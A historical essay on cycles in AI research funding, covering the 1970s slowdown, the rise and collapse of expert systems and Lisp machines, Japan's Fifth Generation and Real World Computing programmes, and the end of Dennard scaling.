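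These figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI, but not a loss of funding. The same is true of other signs of growth. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, according to the slides for Haigh's talk *Artificial Intelligence*. Universities were evidently teaching the subject more widely, but the number of students and teachers could grow while research grants shrank.

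Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words in a large collection of books, and found that "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. This is weaker evidence than the membership figures. He reports that growth in the term's use stalled in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was spending freely on AI, so the count does not track funding. Books attacking AI also raise the count, and several came out in the 1970s.

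The most direct statement about funding is the National Research Council's finding that the flow of DARPA's AI funds to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The finding may not cover the whole period from 1974 to 1980, because the council was describing Roberts's years, which began in 1969, and gave no annual figures for the 1970s. American consumer prices also rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a grant that stayed level in dollars would have lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power. A laboratory director could therefore remember painful cuts even if the accounts showed steady funding.

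Nils Nilsson's history of AI describes the years from about 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" rather than a winter, even though SRI, where he worked, lost its robotics funding. He concedes that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report made basic research harder, but argues that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. He and Bundy may both be right about their own countries. Bundy saw a department shrink in Scotland, whereas the American field was finding money for other work even as Nilsson's laboratory lost its robotics funding.

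### From general reasoning to encoded knowledge

American funders and researchers increasingly turned to programs built around detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, had begun the leading example, DENDRAL, at Stanford in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the philosopher Bruce Buchanan. NASA, which hoped to analyse chemicals on other planets, provided early money, and DARPA later contributed.

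DENDRAL worked out the structure of an organic molecule from its formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule up. Chemistry also has a combinatorial explosion, since 10 carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 different structures, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319. DENDRAL was programmed with chemists' knowledge of which fragments point to which groups of atoms, so it could rule out most candidates and rank the rest by plausibility. For some classes of compound it rivalled expert chemists, but it took almost ten years to develop.

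The same laboratory began MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, in 1972. MYCIN kept its medical rules separate from the part of the program that reasoned with them. Researchers could reuse the reasoning part, which they called "Empty MYCIN", to build expert systems for other fields by adding new rules. Companies began to take an interest in expert systems at the end of the decade.

Lighthill partly anticipated this in 1972, when he praised DENDRAL and wrote that AI programs succeeded only when they contained detailed knowledge of their subject. He concluded that researchers should join the fields where they applied their programs, and predicted that AI would gradually break up as a field. Most researchers accepted his point about knowledge but stayed in AI. Later events also lend some support to Sutherland's defence of basic research, because Stanford's researchers wrote their expert systems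 in Lisp, which John McCarthy had created for general work on machine reasoning.

### A lull in Britain, a redirection in America

Britain had a lull that lasted about ten years, from the Lighthill report to the Alvey Programme. In the United States, the evidence fits a redirection of funding better than a lull, although robotics lost severely and the purchasing power of grants may have fallen. Other countries followed neither pattern. While Lighthill was writing his report, the Japanese government announced a £40 million research programme on automating factory assembly.

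The next approach took hold quickly compared with the time neural networks took to return. Lighthill reported in 1972 that most people in AI admitted to disappointment, and five to ten years later, by the late 1970s or early 1980s, expert systems had become the field's main enthusiasm. They needed no new research community, since the same laboratories could work on them with the same programming language and largely the same funders. But they did not solve the original problem of building an intelligent machine. Daniel Crevier, whose history Muehlhauser quotes, judged that this goal seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier.

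The two countries probably differed partly because their funders wanted different things. DARPA dominated AI funding in the United States much as the SRC did in Britain, but DARPA could also use the results itself, for example in systems to help commanders direct their forces. When it grew impatient, it could ask the same laboratories for more practical work. The SRC was funding AI as science, so once it doubted the science, it had much less reason to continue funding it.

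## Expert systems and Lisp machines in the United States, 1980 to 2000

By about 1980, many American AI researchers had turned from general reasoning to expert systems, and companies soon followed. Spending rose quickly until about 1987, when sales of AI products began to fall and DARPA lost patience. The resulting decline in funding and interest was much clearer than the one in the 1970s. Researchers moved to methods that calculated with probabilities or learned from data, though many of the old rule-based programs stayed in use.

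### How a rule-based system reasons

Like MYCIN, a typical expert system kept its if-then rules apart from its inference engine, the part that works out what follows from them. Suppose a computer maker uses three rules to complete its customers' orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller and the main cabinet has no free slot, add an expansion cabinet.
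3. If the order includes an expansion cabinet, add a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a machine whose main cabinet is full. In forward chaining, the engine starts from these facts and looks for a rule whose conditions they meet. Only rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 now applies and adds an expansion cabinet. The new cabinet makes rule 3 apply, which adds a power supply. The engine stops when no rule can add anything new.

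Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the order needs a second power supply. Rule 3 adds one if there is an expansion cabinet, so the engine checks rule 2, which requires a controller and a full cabinet, and then rule 1, which requires a disk drive. The order includes a disk drive, so the answer is yes. Diagnostic programs such as MYCIN mostly chained backwards from a suspected cause, while programs that assembled something chained forwards.

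The most famous commercial example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn orders for its VAX computers into complete specifications. DEC had failed to write a conventional program for the job. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, who gave the warning of 1984) delivered the first version in 1980, with 480 rules. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland translate one XCON rule, about fitting disks into cabinets, into English. Its first condition checks that the program has reached the step of mounting parts in containers. Programmers thus used conditions both to describe computers and to control which group of rules could act at each stage.

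XCON's reported savings were a persuasive advertisement for expert systems. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts them at $25 million a year and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. DEC itself claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system.

### Why adding rules stopped paying

Rules took a lot of work to collect. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's programme of that name, reports that MYCIN took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, or about two a month for each person. Some of that time went into inventing the method, so later projects could work faster, but engineers still had to interview new experts for every new subject. DARPA planned groups of expert systems with 30,000 rules, which would have taken more than 1,250 person-years to write at MYCIN's pace.

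Even a large collection of rules could fail abruptly, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Suppose the computer maker introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 still adds a separate one, which can then lead to an unnecessary cabinet and power supply. The program gives no warning, because nothing in rule 1 records the assumption that drives need separate controllers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Most systems also relied on ready-made tactics instead of first principles, so they could not work out an answer when the tactics failed.

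An engineer can repair rule 1 by adding a condition, but must then check every other rule that depends on its result. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. XCON's original 480 rules made about 115,000 pairs. Within seven years the program had 6,200 rules, 13 times as many, which made about 19 million pairs, 167 times as many. The rules in most pairs did not interact, but engineers had to know which ones did. About half the rules also changed every year as DEC changed its products.

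Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below either estimate of XCON's savings, so XCON was probably still worth maintaining. But DEC was a computer company with a very large number of orders to process. Haigh argues that the market failed because most other buyers could not build the skills they needed, especially while a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up wages.

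DARPA hoped to avoid some of this cost with a general-purpose shell, a reusable reasoning program like Empty MYCIN. In 1984 it chose two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Edward Feigenbaum had helped found. Teknowledge's software arrived late and incomplete. IntelliCorp's researchers built several useful components but did not get them to work together. Both companies went back to building custom systems for individual clients. According to Senator, shells made a poor business because most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, which a shell did not include.

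Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, started Cyc to write down the everyday knowledge that narrow expert systems lacked. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules without becoming able to do so. This is good evidence that a shortage of rules was not the only reason expert systems had plateaued.

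Some of these weaknesses were publicly known well before the bust. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called expert systems the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research, but thought only fundamental breakthroughs could overcome their weaknesses. Spending kept rising for about two more years.

### Government and company money

DARPA intended to spend $1 billion over ten years on Strategic Computing, which it announced in 1983. The programme was to produce an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing naval battles. About 60 per cent of the money was to go to industry. The National Research Council gives these figures for the boom, in millions of dollars:

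| Year | Federal AI research, including Strategic Computing | Federal AI research, excluding it | DARPA basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 36 |

The first column exaggerates the growth of AI research. It exceeds the second by $92 million in 1987, when Strategic Computing's whole budget was $102.3 million, so it evidently includes almost all of that budget. Roland and Shiman put the programme's spending on AI technology that year at only $22.9 million. Most of the rest went to parallel computers, microelectronics and the military applications.

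DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million in 1988, but civilian agencies increased theirs by $8.5 million, so total federal spending on basic AI research rose slightly. The figures end that year, just before the worst years of the downturn.

Companies spent much more than the federal government. Senator's typical estimate of commercial spending in 1985, about $1 billion, is more than six times the federal total for that year, including Strategic Computing. Companies presumably spent most of this money on building and selling systems, since DEC, IBM, General Electric, General Motors and others were developing them for their own use. If companies lost confidence, the AI industry could therefore shrink very quickly with little effect on university research.

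### The collapse of the Lisp machine makers

Many expert-system developers used Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Lisp stores both data and programs as lists of linked nodes, and each node holds the address of an item and the address of the next node. On the PDP-10, a DEC computer common in AI laboratories, addresses were 18 bits long, so a program could reach only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, memory locations. Large expert systems needed many more. Several users also had to share one PDP-10, which left little computing power for the interactive tools that Lisp programmers wanted.

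At MIT, Tom Knight and his colleagues built a single-user computer with circuits and instructions suited to Lisp. In one comparison, a short program took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 but only 160 on Knight's machine. In 1980, 21 people, most of them from MIT's AI laboratory, founded Symbolics to sell such computers. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report in *Symbolics, Inc* that the company's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in the 1986 fiscal year to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Revenue from training, consulting and other services doubled to $25.5 million over the same period, but this did not make up for the fall. The company later filed for bankruptcy.

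Its competitors also suffered. Texas Instruments lost money on industrial automation and AI in 1987. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* attributes part of the loss to a major customer's bankruptcy. That customer was presumably Lisp Machine Inc., the other company from the MIT laboratory.

The main cause was competition from general-purpose workstations made by companies such as Sun Microsystems, which had far more customers, improved quickly and cost much less. Graylin and colleagues also blame Symbolics' management. The company designed its own chips, circuit boards, operating system and even its own email program, and its engineers often pursued whatever interested them. It also depended heavily on DARPA-funded projects, which used many of its machines.

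AI research suffered less than the fall in Lisp machine sales suggests, because a laboratory could buy a Sun workstation instead of a Symbolics machine and continue the same research for less money. The collapse in sales hurt investors, however, and it coincided with disappointment in expert systems, so the whole industry appeared to be failing.

### DARPA turns to faster computers

Strategic Computing faced budget cuts before DARPA lost faith in AI. A deficit-reduction law of December 1985 forced cuts across the government, and DARPA's 1986 budget for computing research fell from $244.5 million in January to $169.4 million in July. Some projects lost money for reasons unrelated to their results, which makes the case harder to interpret.

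The policy changed in September 1987, when Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, took charge of the office. He had recently argued that AI had no general principles, and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks. He thought existing AI methods could not reach the field's goals, however much was spent on them. He also thought DARPA's budget was too small to force a breakthrough, so the agency should support fields that were already advancing.

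The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Expert systems were cut more deeply than the rest, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, and began small programmes in machine learning and neural networks. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

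DARPA's information sciences budget fell 37 per cent between 1991 and 1996, so that recovery may not have lasted. No single data series covers both periods, but the available figures fit two falls in support with a partial recovery between them better than one long decline.

Schwartz favoured parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors. DARPA had supported several of these machines because it expected AI to need them. One was the Connection Machine, whose 1987 version had about 65,000 simple processors. By then Stephen Squires, who managed the work, had realised that such machines also suited numerical calculation. DARPA placed at least 16 of that version with various organisations, partly with money from the Navy and the missile defence programme.

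Squires also helped write a White House report that proposed adding $1.74 billion over five years to federal spending on high-performance computing and networks. The report left out AI. The resulting programme took over Strategic Computing's parallel computer work and, Roland and Shiman write, received far more money in the 1990s than Strategic Computing ever had. Strategic Computing's budget fell from a peak of $132 million in 1988 to less than $100 million in 1990, partly because the computer work moved to the new programme.

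DARPA had expected faster computers to remove the main obstacle to expert systems. When the computers arrived, gathering and maintaining the knowledge these systems needed was still expensive. But people found other uses for the computers, so DARPA could move its money to a field that was advancing instead of waiting for a new approach to AI.

### Who left and who stayed

Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, participation in the large conferences grew by a factor of 3.76 between 2011 and 2019.

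Attendance reached its low point at least ten years after the market collapsed, which suggests that the departure of salespeople and investors was not the only cause. Attendance probably also fell because grants had become harder to get, which reduced the number of jobs for young researchers, and because people who used neural networks or statistical methods often preferred their own conferences. The conference now known as NeurIPS, for example, began in 1987 and was much larger than AAAI's by the 2010s. Attendance figures cannot show how much each cause contributed.

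Companies closed or renamed their AI groups. Some people in the industry returned to research. Richard Fikes, who had led IntelliCorp's work for DARPA, left for a research professorship at Stanford in October 1987 because he wanted steadier funding. Frederick Hayes-Roth, his counterpart at Teknowledge, went back to consulting.

University departments were more stable, and teaching expanded. The Association for Computing Machinery recommended AI as an elective in its 1978 model curriculum. Its 1991 version, published during the bust, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for all computer science students, though with only nine hours of lectures. Most established professors also stayed, so the United States kept the people who could train a new generation when interest returned.

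### Probabilities, past cases and data

The most important new approach within AI dealt with uncertainty. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to each conclusion but calculated it by rather arbitrary rules. In the 1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities consistently. A network has a node for each fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node stores the probability of its fact for every combination of its direct causes.

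Suppose a computer fails to start exactly when its power supply or its disk is faulty. Each fault has an independent probability of 0.1, so the probability that the computer fails to start is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it does fail, the probability that the power supply is faulty is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. If a technician then finds that the disk is faulty, that probability drops back to 10 per cent, because the disk already explains the failure. A simple rule such as "if the computer does not start, suspect the power supply" still gives the same conclusion after the technician finds the faulty disk. Programmers would have to write another rule for that case, and for every other combination of causes.

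A Bayesian network also keeps the calculation manageable because it needs fewer probabilities. A complete table for 20 yes-or-no facts needs 2²⁰ − 1 probabilities, which is more than a million. If each fact has at most two direct causes, the network needs at most 20 × 2² = 80.

Pearl published his main book on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, just as the expert-system market was failing. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, recalled that prominent people from both the logical and neural network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published a textbook that emphasized these methods and soon became the standard one. Companies also used the methods. In 1993 Microsoft began a project that used Bayesian networks to judge when a computer user needed help, which became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. Some of the project's researchers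 had worked on similar systems for NASA as students at Stanford.

Case-based reasoning was meant to reduce the work of gathering knowledge. A case-based program stores past problems with their solutions, finds the case most like a new problem, and adapts its solution. A company with good repair records therefore needs fewer interviews with its engineers. The subject dominated AAAI's 1990 conference, though Senator notes that many applications only retrieved similar cases without adapting their solutions.

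Data mining went further by searching large databases for patterns nobody had written down. An annual conference on the subject, sponsored by AAAI from 1995, became independent in 1999. By then companies were recording far more of their business in databases, so programs could learn some of what knowledge engineers once had to ask about.

### Where the old rules went

Expert systems also survived as parts of other software, where few people called them AI. Senator describes how database programs such as Oracle's added rule processing, and how programmers rewrote expert system tools in general-purpose languages so that they could run on ordinary computers. Building rules into other software suited large companies better than a separate AI program. An airline's staff, for example, may change one reservation several times over several days, so the airline relies mainly on the database that tracks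 the reservation, and any rules have to work with that database.

Researchers lost interest in expert systems sooner than users did. In 1989 AAAI established a separate conference for systems already in use. Six of its 30 papers that year had "expert" in the title, compared with eight of 21 in 1991 and one of 17 in 1995. The word had meanwhile disappeared from titles at AAAI's main research conference. Title counts are an imperfect measure, but this order is plausible, since a company has no reason to switch off a working program just because researchers have lost interest in it.

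A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use. It put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, or roughly 70 per cent of the commercial AI market. This implies a commercial AI market of about $360 million, far below the $1 billion of 1985. The comparison is rough, because the 1985 figure included companies' spending on their own systems and the later one left out rules built into other software. Even so, it suggests that ten years after the bust the separate AI industry was still much smaller than in 1985.

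Patents, by contrast, increased. The council's broad count rose about ninefold between 1985 and 1996, and its narrower count, limited to AI, expert systems and neural networks, rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996. Changes in patent rules probably inflated both counts. IBM, Hitachi and Motorola held the most AI-related patents, which fits the view that large manufacturers were building AI techniques into ordinary products.

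### Whether the slump lasted two decades

Haigh's description of a "two-decade slump" fits the history of public interest in AI. He finds in Communications of the ACM that references to AI in English-language books fell steeply in the 1990s and by 2010 were less than a third as common as at their peak. Conference attendance took about two decades to recover. The market for expert-system software and Lisp machines collapsed and never returned in its old form.

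He also points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. This is weak evidence of a slump in research, because the award often comes decades after the work. Feigenbaum received it for expert systems in 1994, long after the boom had ended. Pearl received it in 2011 for research he published mainly in the 1980s and developed further during the winter.

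AI research still progressed during these two decades. Bayesian networks appeared in the standard textbook within seven years of Pearl's book and in commercial software within nine. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI became more pluralistic once researchers lost faith in the dominant approach, and he acknowledges that teaching and research probably held up better than the decline in discussion of AI suggests.

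The evidence on research investment lies between these two. DARPA's AI budgets clearly fell at the end of the 1980s, and its basic research funding probably fell again in the 1990s. Private spending dropped much further. The budget figures end in 1996 and never covered the whole field, so they support a lull of several years but cannot show whether it lasted twenty.

The succession lag also depends on what counts as the successor. Probabilistic methods became the leading approach in AI teaching and much of its research about eight years after DARPA changed course in 1987, but they did not restore the field's earlier commercial investment. Deep learning did so in the 2010s, roughly 25 years after the bust. A forecaster needs both figures to capture how long investors stayed away and how much researchers achieved in the meantime.

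## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its European counterparts, 1982 to 2001

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a national project to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge. It called them the fifth generation because they would follow machines built with vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated circuits. When the project ended ten years later, MITI was already starting another of similar size, with neural networks among its main subjects. It therefore funded neural networks, which eventually succeeded symbolic AI, about 20 years before they became dominant.

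### Computing by inference

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to run the project, and Japan's computer makers lent it staff. ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. For example, a programmer might write the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. When asked for Ana's grandchildren, the computer replaces the question with two smaller ones, who Ana's children are and who their children are. Each replacement is one logical inference. If Ana's children are Ben and Carla, one processor can look for Ben's children while another looks for Carla's.

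ICOT's own language, KL1, divided a program into many small processes that passed values to one another. Each process waited until the value it needed arrived, so programmers did not have to work out the order of events by hand. They still had to spread the work evenly, which is hard when nobody can predict which branches of a search will grow.

According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the project had three stages. Researchers first built machines that made one inference at a time, then moved to parallel machines, and finally wrote software and applications for them. They planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one.

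### What ICOT delivered

In March 1993, the ministry's evaluation committee, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会, reported in *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* that ICOT and its partner companies had built five models of a parallel inference machine, with more than 1,000 processors in all. The largest had 512 processors and reached 156 million inferences a second, above the original target of 100 million and about 100 times the speed of a mainframe.

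The machines also sped up difficult programs. A theorem prover called MGTP ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. With better algorithms as well, it was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as the best-known provers on workstations. It settled some open questions about quasigroups, whose multiplication tables contain each symbol once in every row and column. A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times as fast, even though that task is less suited to parallel computing. This was impressive engineering, but when the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of a problem, even a 200-fold speedup makes only slightly larger problems solvable.

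ICOT also gave up some of its original goals, including computers that understood speech and pictures. Researchers found that handling speech and pictures as knowledge would require an enormous, well-organised stock of background facts, the same obstacle that Cyc met in the United States. From the middle of the project they concentrated on written language and general methods, and they never built the promised interfaces.

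Opinions of the project depend on which goals the reviewer has in mind. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for hardware and software. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI never aimed for commercial success, because it wanted to fund basic research that would also benefit other countries. Tech Monitor reported in 1992 that the ministry had admitted failing to build computers that reason as people do, and that most of the companies had made only one-off prototypes. The ministry's own committee praised the science but concluded that companies could not turn the results into products within a few years. That conclusion matters most for research investment, because it meant that private funding would not replace state funding.

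### Why ordinary processors won

The processors in one of the two largest machines each ran about 0.3 million inferences a second, and those in the other about 0.6 million. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary computers, which reached 3.7 million on a workstation with DEC's new Alpha chip (Uchida 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*). One commercial processor was therefore six to twelve times as fast as one of the special ones, and 42 commercial processors would have matched the 512-processor machine's peak speed. The comparison favors the workstation, which did not have to coordinate its work with other processors, but the gap is large.

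A processor designed for logic programs saves steps, for example by checking what kind of data it has fetched while it carries out an instruction. This gives a one-time gain in speed, while makers of general-purpose chips sold to the whole computer market and could pay for frequent new designs. If special hardware starts out five times as fast and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, the ordinary processors catch up in about three and a half years. ICOT's partners needed much of that time to design a machine, build it and write its software. Sun's workstations had beaten Lisp machines for the same reason.

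The software outlasted the hardware. In August 1992 ICOT put 77 programs on the internet for free, but many ran only on its own machines. MITI then paid for a follow-on project to remove this obstacle. Its engineers wrote KLIC, a compiler that translated KL1 into the common language C. By late 1994 people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded 12,000 files, mostly for research and teaching.

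### The money and the people

MITI did not commit the whole budget in advance, but decided how much to spend according to the results so far. In the end it spent about ¥54 billion over 11 years, one more than planned. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to $417 million. Uchida's figures show how quickly the project then shrank:

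| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | ICOT staff | Staff at contracted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The budget fell by 82 per cent in two years and the number of people by 85 per cent. Few people lost their jobs, because most were employees of the computer makers, which normally called their researchers back after a few years anyway. Many who returned went on to develop parallel machines and distributed software. About 30 others moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. ICOT closed in March 1995.

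*제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황 [Hwang], 1992), a Korean assessment of the project's merits and failings, reports that 184 scientists and engineers under 35 had worked at ICOT and that many observers considered their training its greatest achievement. They were trained in logic programming and parallel computing, but only parallel computing was about to become more important.

### Real World Computing

The new programme, Real World Computing, instead aimed to give computers something like intuition by having them learn from data. In JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1992), a MITI official explained that computers already handled calculation and logical inference well but could not cope with vague, incomplete or changing information. Possible uses included early diagnosis of cancer and telephones that translate.

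MITI planned to spend about $500 million over ten years, according to the United Nations University's *Computational bases*. At Ishikawa's exchange rate that is ¥6.5 billion a year, slightly less than the Fifth Generation received in 1991 but more than its annual average. About 10 per cent was to go to Japanese universities and the national Electrotechnical Laboratory, and 15 per cent to institutes abroad. A partnership of about a dozen companies would receive the rest, half for a central laboratory in Tsukuba and half for the companies' own laboratories.

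The planners wanted a parallel computer with about a million processors, a neural machine with a million artificial neurons, and devices that computed with light. Logic programming remained part of the plan because MITI expected future systems to combine all these approaches, as Kahaner (1992) reported from a workshop in Tokyo that March.

The best-documented results were in parallel computing. HPCwire reported that the partnership had linked 32 personal computers into a system as powerful as a small supercomputer, for 20 to 40 per cent of the price. This was nearly the opposite of ICOT's approach, because it used cheap mass-produced processors instead of competing with them. The partnership's cluster software, SCore, stayed in use after the programme ended in 2001. The partnership also made a collection of recordings for music recognition researchers, who used it for a long time.

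The programme is harder to judge than the Fifth Generation. Kanada (2004), who worked there for three years, writes in *RWCP* that it attracted less attention and that its website disappeared after June 2003. The planned budget is also not a record of what MITI finally spent. But the programme produced no advance in neural networks comparable to back-propagation.

### Why early money brought no early breakthrough

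The planners knew in 1992 that neural network models were simple, that back-propagation took a great deal of computing time, and that applications were small. Their remedy was special hardware. They imagined a million neurons in groups of 1,000, with every neuron connected to every other in its group, for a total of about a billion connections. A typical neural accelerator of the time could update a billion connections a second, so it would have needed more than 11 days to go through a million training examples once. The planned machine was to make 10 trillion updates a second and finish in 100 seconds.

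The lack of training data was probably a bigger obstacle than network size. The network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012 had about 650,000 neurons, fewer than MITI's planners had in mind. It learned from more than a million labelled photographs, a collection of a kind that did not exist in 1992. The planned research on neural systems covered neuron models, chips, simulators, a programming language and an operating system, but did not include collecting large numbers of examples. Without them, nobody could have found out which designs improved with scale.

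The planners also did not know which neural model to build. They asked for hardware flexible enough to run many kinds, because better ones might still appear. This was sensible, but it meant designing a machine before anyone knew which models it would need to run. ICOT had at least settled on logic programming before it built its parallel machines.

Neural networks also shared the money with parallel computing, optical devices and general theory. An equal split of the partnership's $375 million among the four areas would have given neural systems about $9 million a year, less than the $14 million a year that DARPA approved for its neural network programme in the late 1980s. MITI intended rival approaches to compete for five years before a review narrowed them down. This protected it against a single bad choice but limited what it could spend on neural networks, the approach that eventually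 succeeded. A larger share would still not have produced the photographs or cheap computing power that neural networks lacked, which came later from the internet and the consumer electronics market.

### Alvey, ESPRIT and South Korea

MITI's 1981 announcement of the Fifth Generation project alarmed governments elsewhere. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, calls it a shock to which Western researchers quickly adapted. Haigh describes in *Communications of the ACM* how Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, used it to campaign for massive public investment in the United States. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing program in 1983.

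Britain's Alvey Programme, which began the same year, had a budget of about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from companies. The European Community's ESPRIT followed in 1984 and grew to about $5.6 billion. Both programmes also funded microelectronics and software engineering, so these totals are a poor measure of AI spending. Alvey's organisers called their AI work "intelligent knowledge-based systems", avoiding the term "artificial intelligence", which had been awkward in Britain since the Lighthill report.

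Both programmes funded joint projects in which researchers stayed with their own companies and universities, and neither had a central laboratory like ICOT. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considers this way of organising research the Japanese project's main effect abroad. Previously, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders.

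Alvey's funding ran out at the end of the 1980s, and the British government replaced it with a smaller scheme. British groups that wanted large joint projects turned increasingly to ESPRIT. The European Community renewed that programme several times until 1998, when the Information Society Technologies programme replaced it. Permanent staff had to find a new grant at each change but could keep their jobs. Researchers on short contracts were at greater risk of losing theirs.

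South Korea's government also set up joint research projects similar to Japan's. Haigh says that AI funding and publications rose there during the American winter but gives no amounts, and growth from a very small base would be unsurprising. The claim is still useful evidence that the winter was not worldwide. South Korea probably had no large expert-system industry to collapse, and its government was expanding research in general.

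### Ending on schedule

DARPA cut its AI spending when a new office head lost faith in the methods. MITI didn't need a similar loss of faith to stop funding the Fifth Generation project, because the project already had an end date. Hwang writes that people had expected disappointing results since the late 1980s, yet the project received ¥7.2 billion in 1991. Its budget then halved just as the machines began to work well.

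The timetable also meant that MITI had to choose a successor before it could know how the Fifth Generation would turn out. Committees with more than 100 researchers studied the options in 1989 and 1990, before MGTP achieved its best results on the parallel machine in late 1991. Committees of that size also find it easier to include each specialist's field than to leave one out, which may explain why the plan combined neural networks with optical computing. Politics influenced the choice too. According to Hwang, MITI invited the United States to take part partly to answer complaints that Japan lived off other countries' research. Treleaven read the documents for the new programme and found them strikingly similar to the 1982 plan.

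MITI left no gap between the Fifth Generation project and Real World Computing. The founding committee for Real World Computing met on 19 and 20 May 1992, less than two weeks before ICOT's closing conference opened. The programme's new laboratory was due to open that October, while ICOT still had more than two years to run. Measured by MITI's funding, the succession lag was close to zero, compared with more than 20 years for AI as a whole.

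A fixed-term programme is not always replaced quickly when it ends. Like the Fifth Generation project, Britain's Alvey programme ended on schedule, but the country chose not to fund another of the same size. MITI kept funding advanced computing because it had decided to support the field for another decade, whether or not the next technology was ready.

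## The end of Dennard scaling and the turn to parallel and specialised chips, 2004 onward

Ordinary processors overtook Lisp machines and Japan's inference machines because they became much faster every few years without running much hotter. That stopped in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer use them to make a single processor much faster, so they put several processors on each chip. Demand later shifted towards chips that do only certain kinds of calculation well. Spending on chip research kept growing.

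### Why smaller transistors did not overheat

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking transistors without increasing the heat from each unit of chip area. A transistor in a processor is a tiny switch, and it uses most of its power when it changes state. That power is roughly

P = CV²f,

where C is the capacitance (the charge the switch has to move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second.

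Suppose engineers divide every dimension, and the voltage, by k. Capacitance depends on the area of the switch divided by the thickness of its insulating layer. The area shrinks by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. A smaller switch also works faster, so the frequency can rise by k. Each transistor then uses

(C/k) × (V/k)² × kf = CV²f/k².

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. The two effects cancel, so the power per unit area stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. With k = 1.4, each new generation of chips has about twice as many transistors, running 40 per cent faster, with no extra heat. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it doesn't cover their speed or power.

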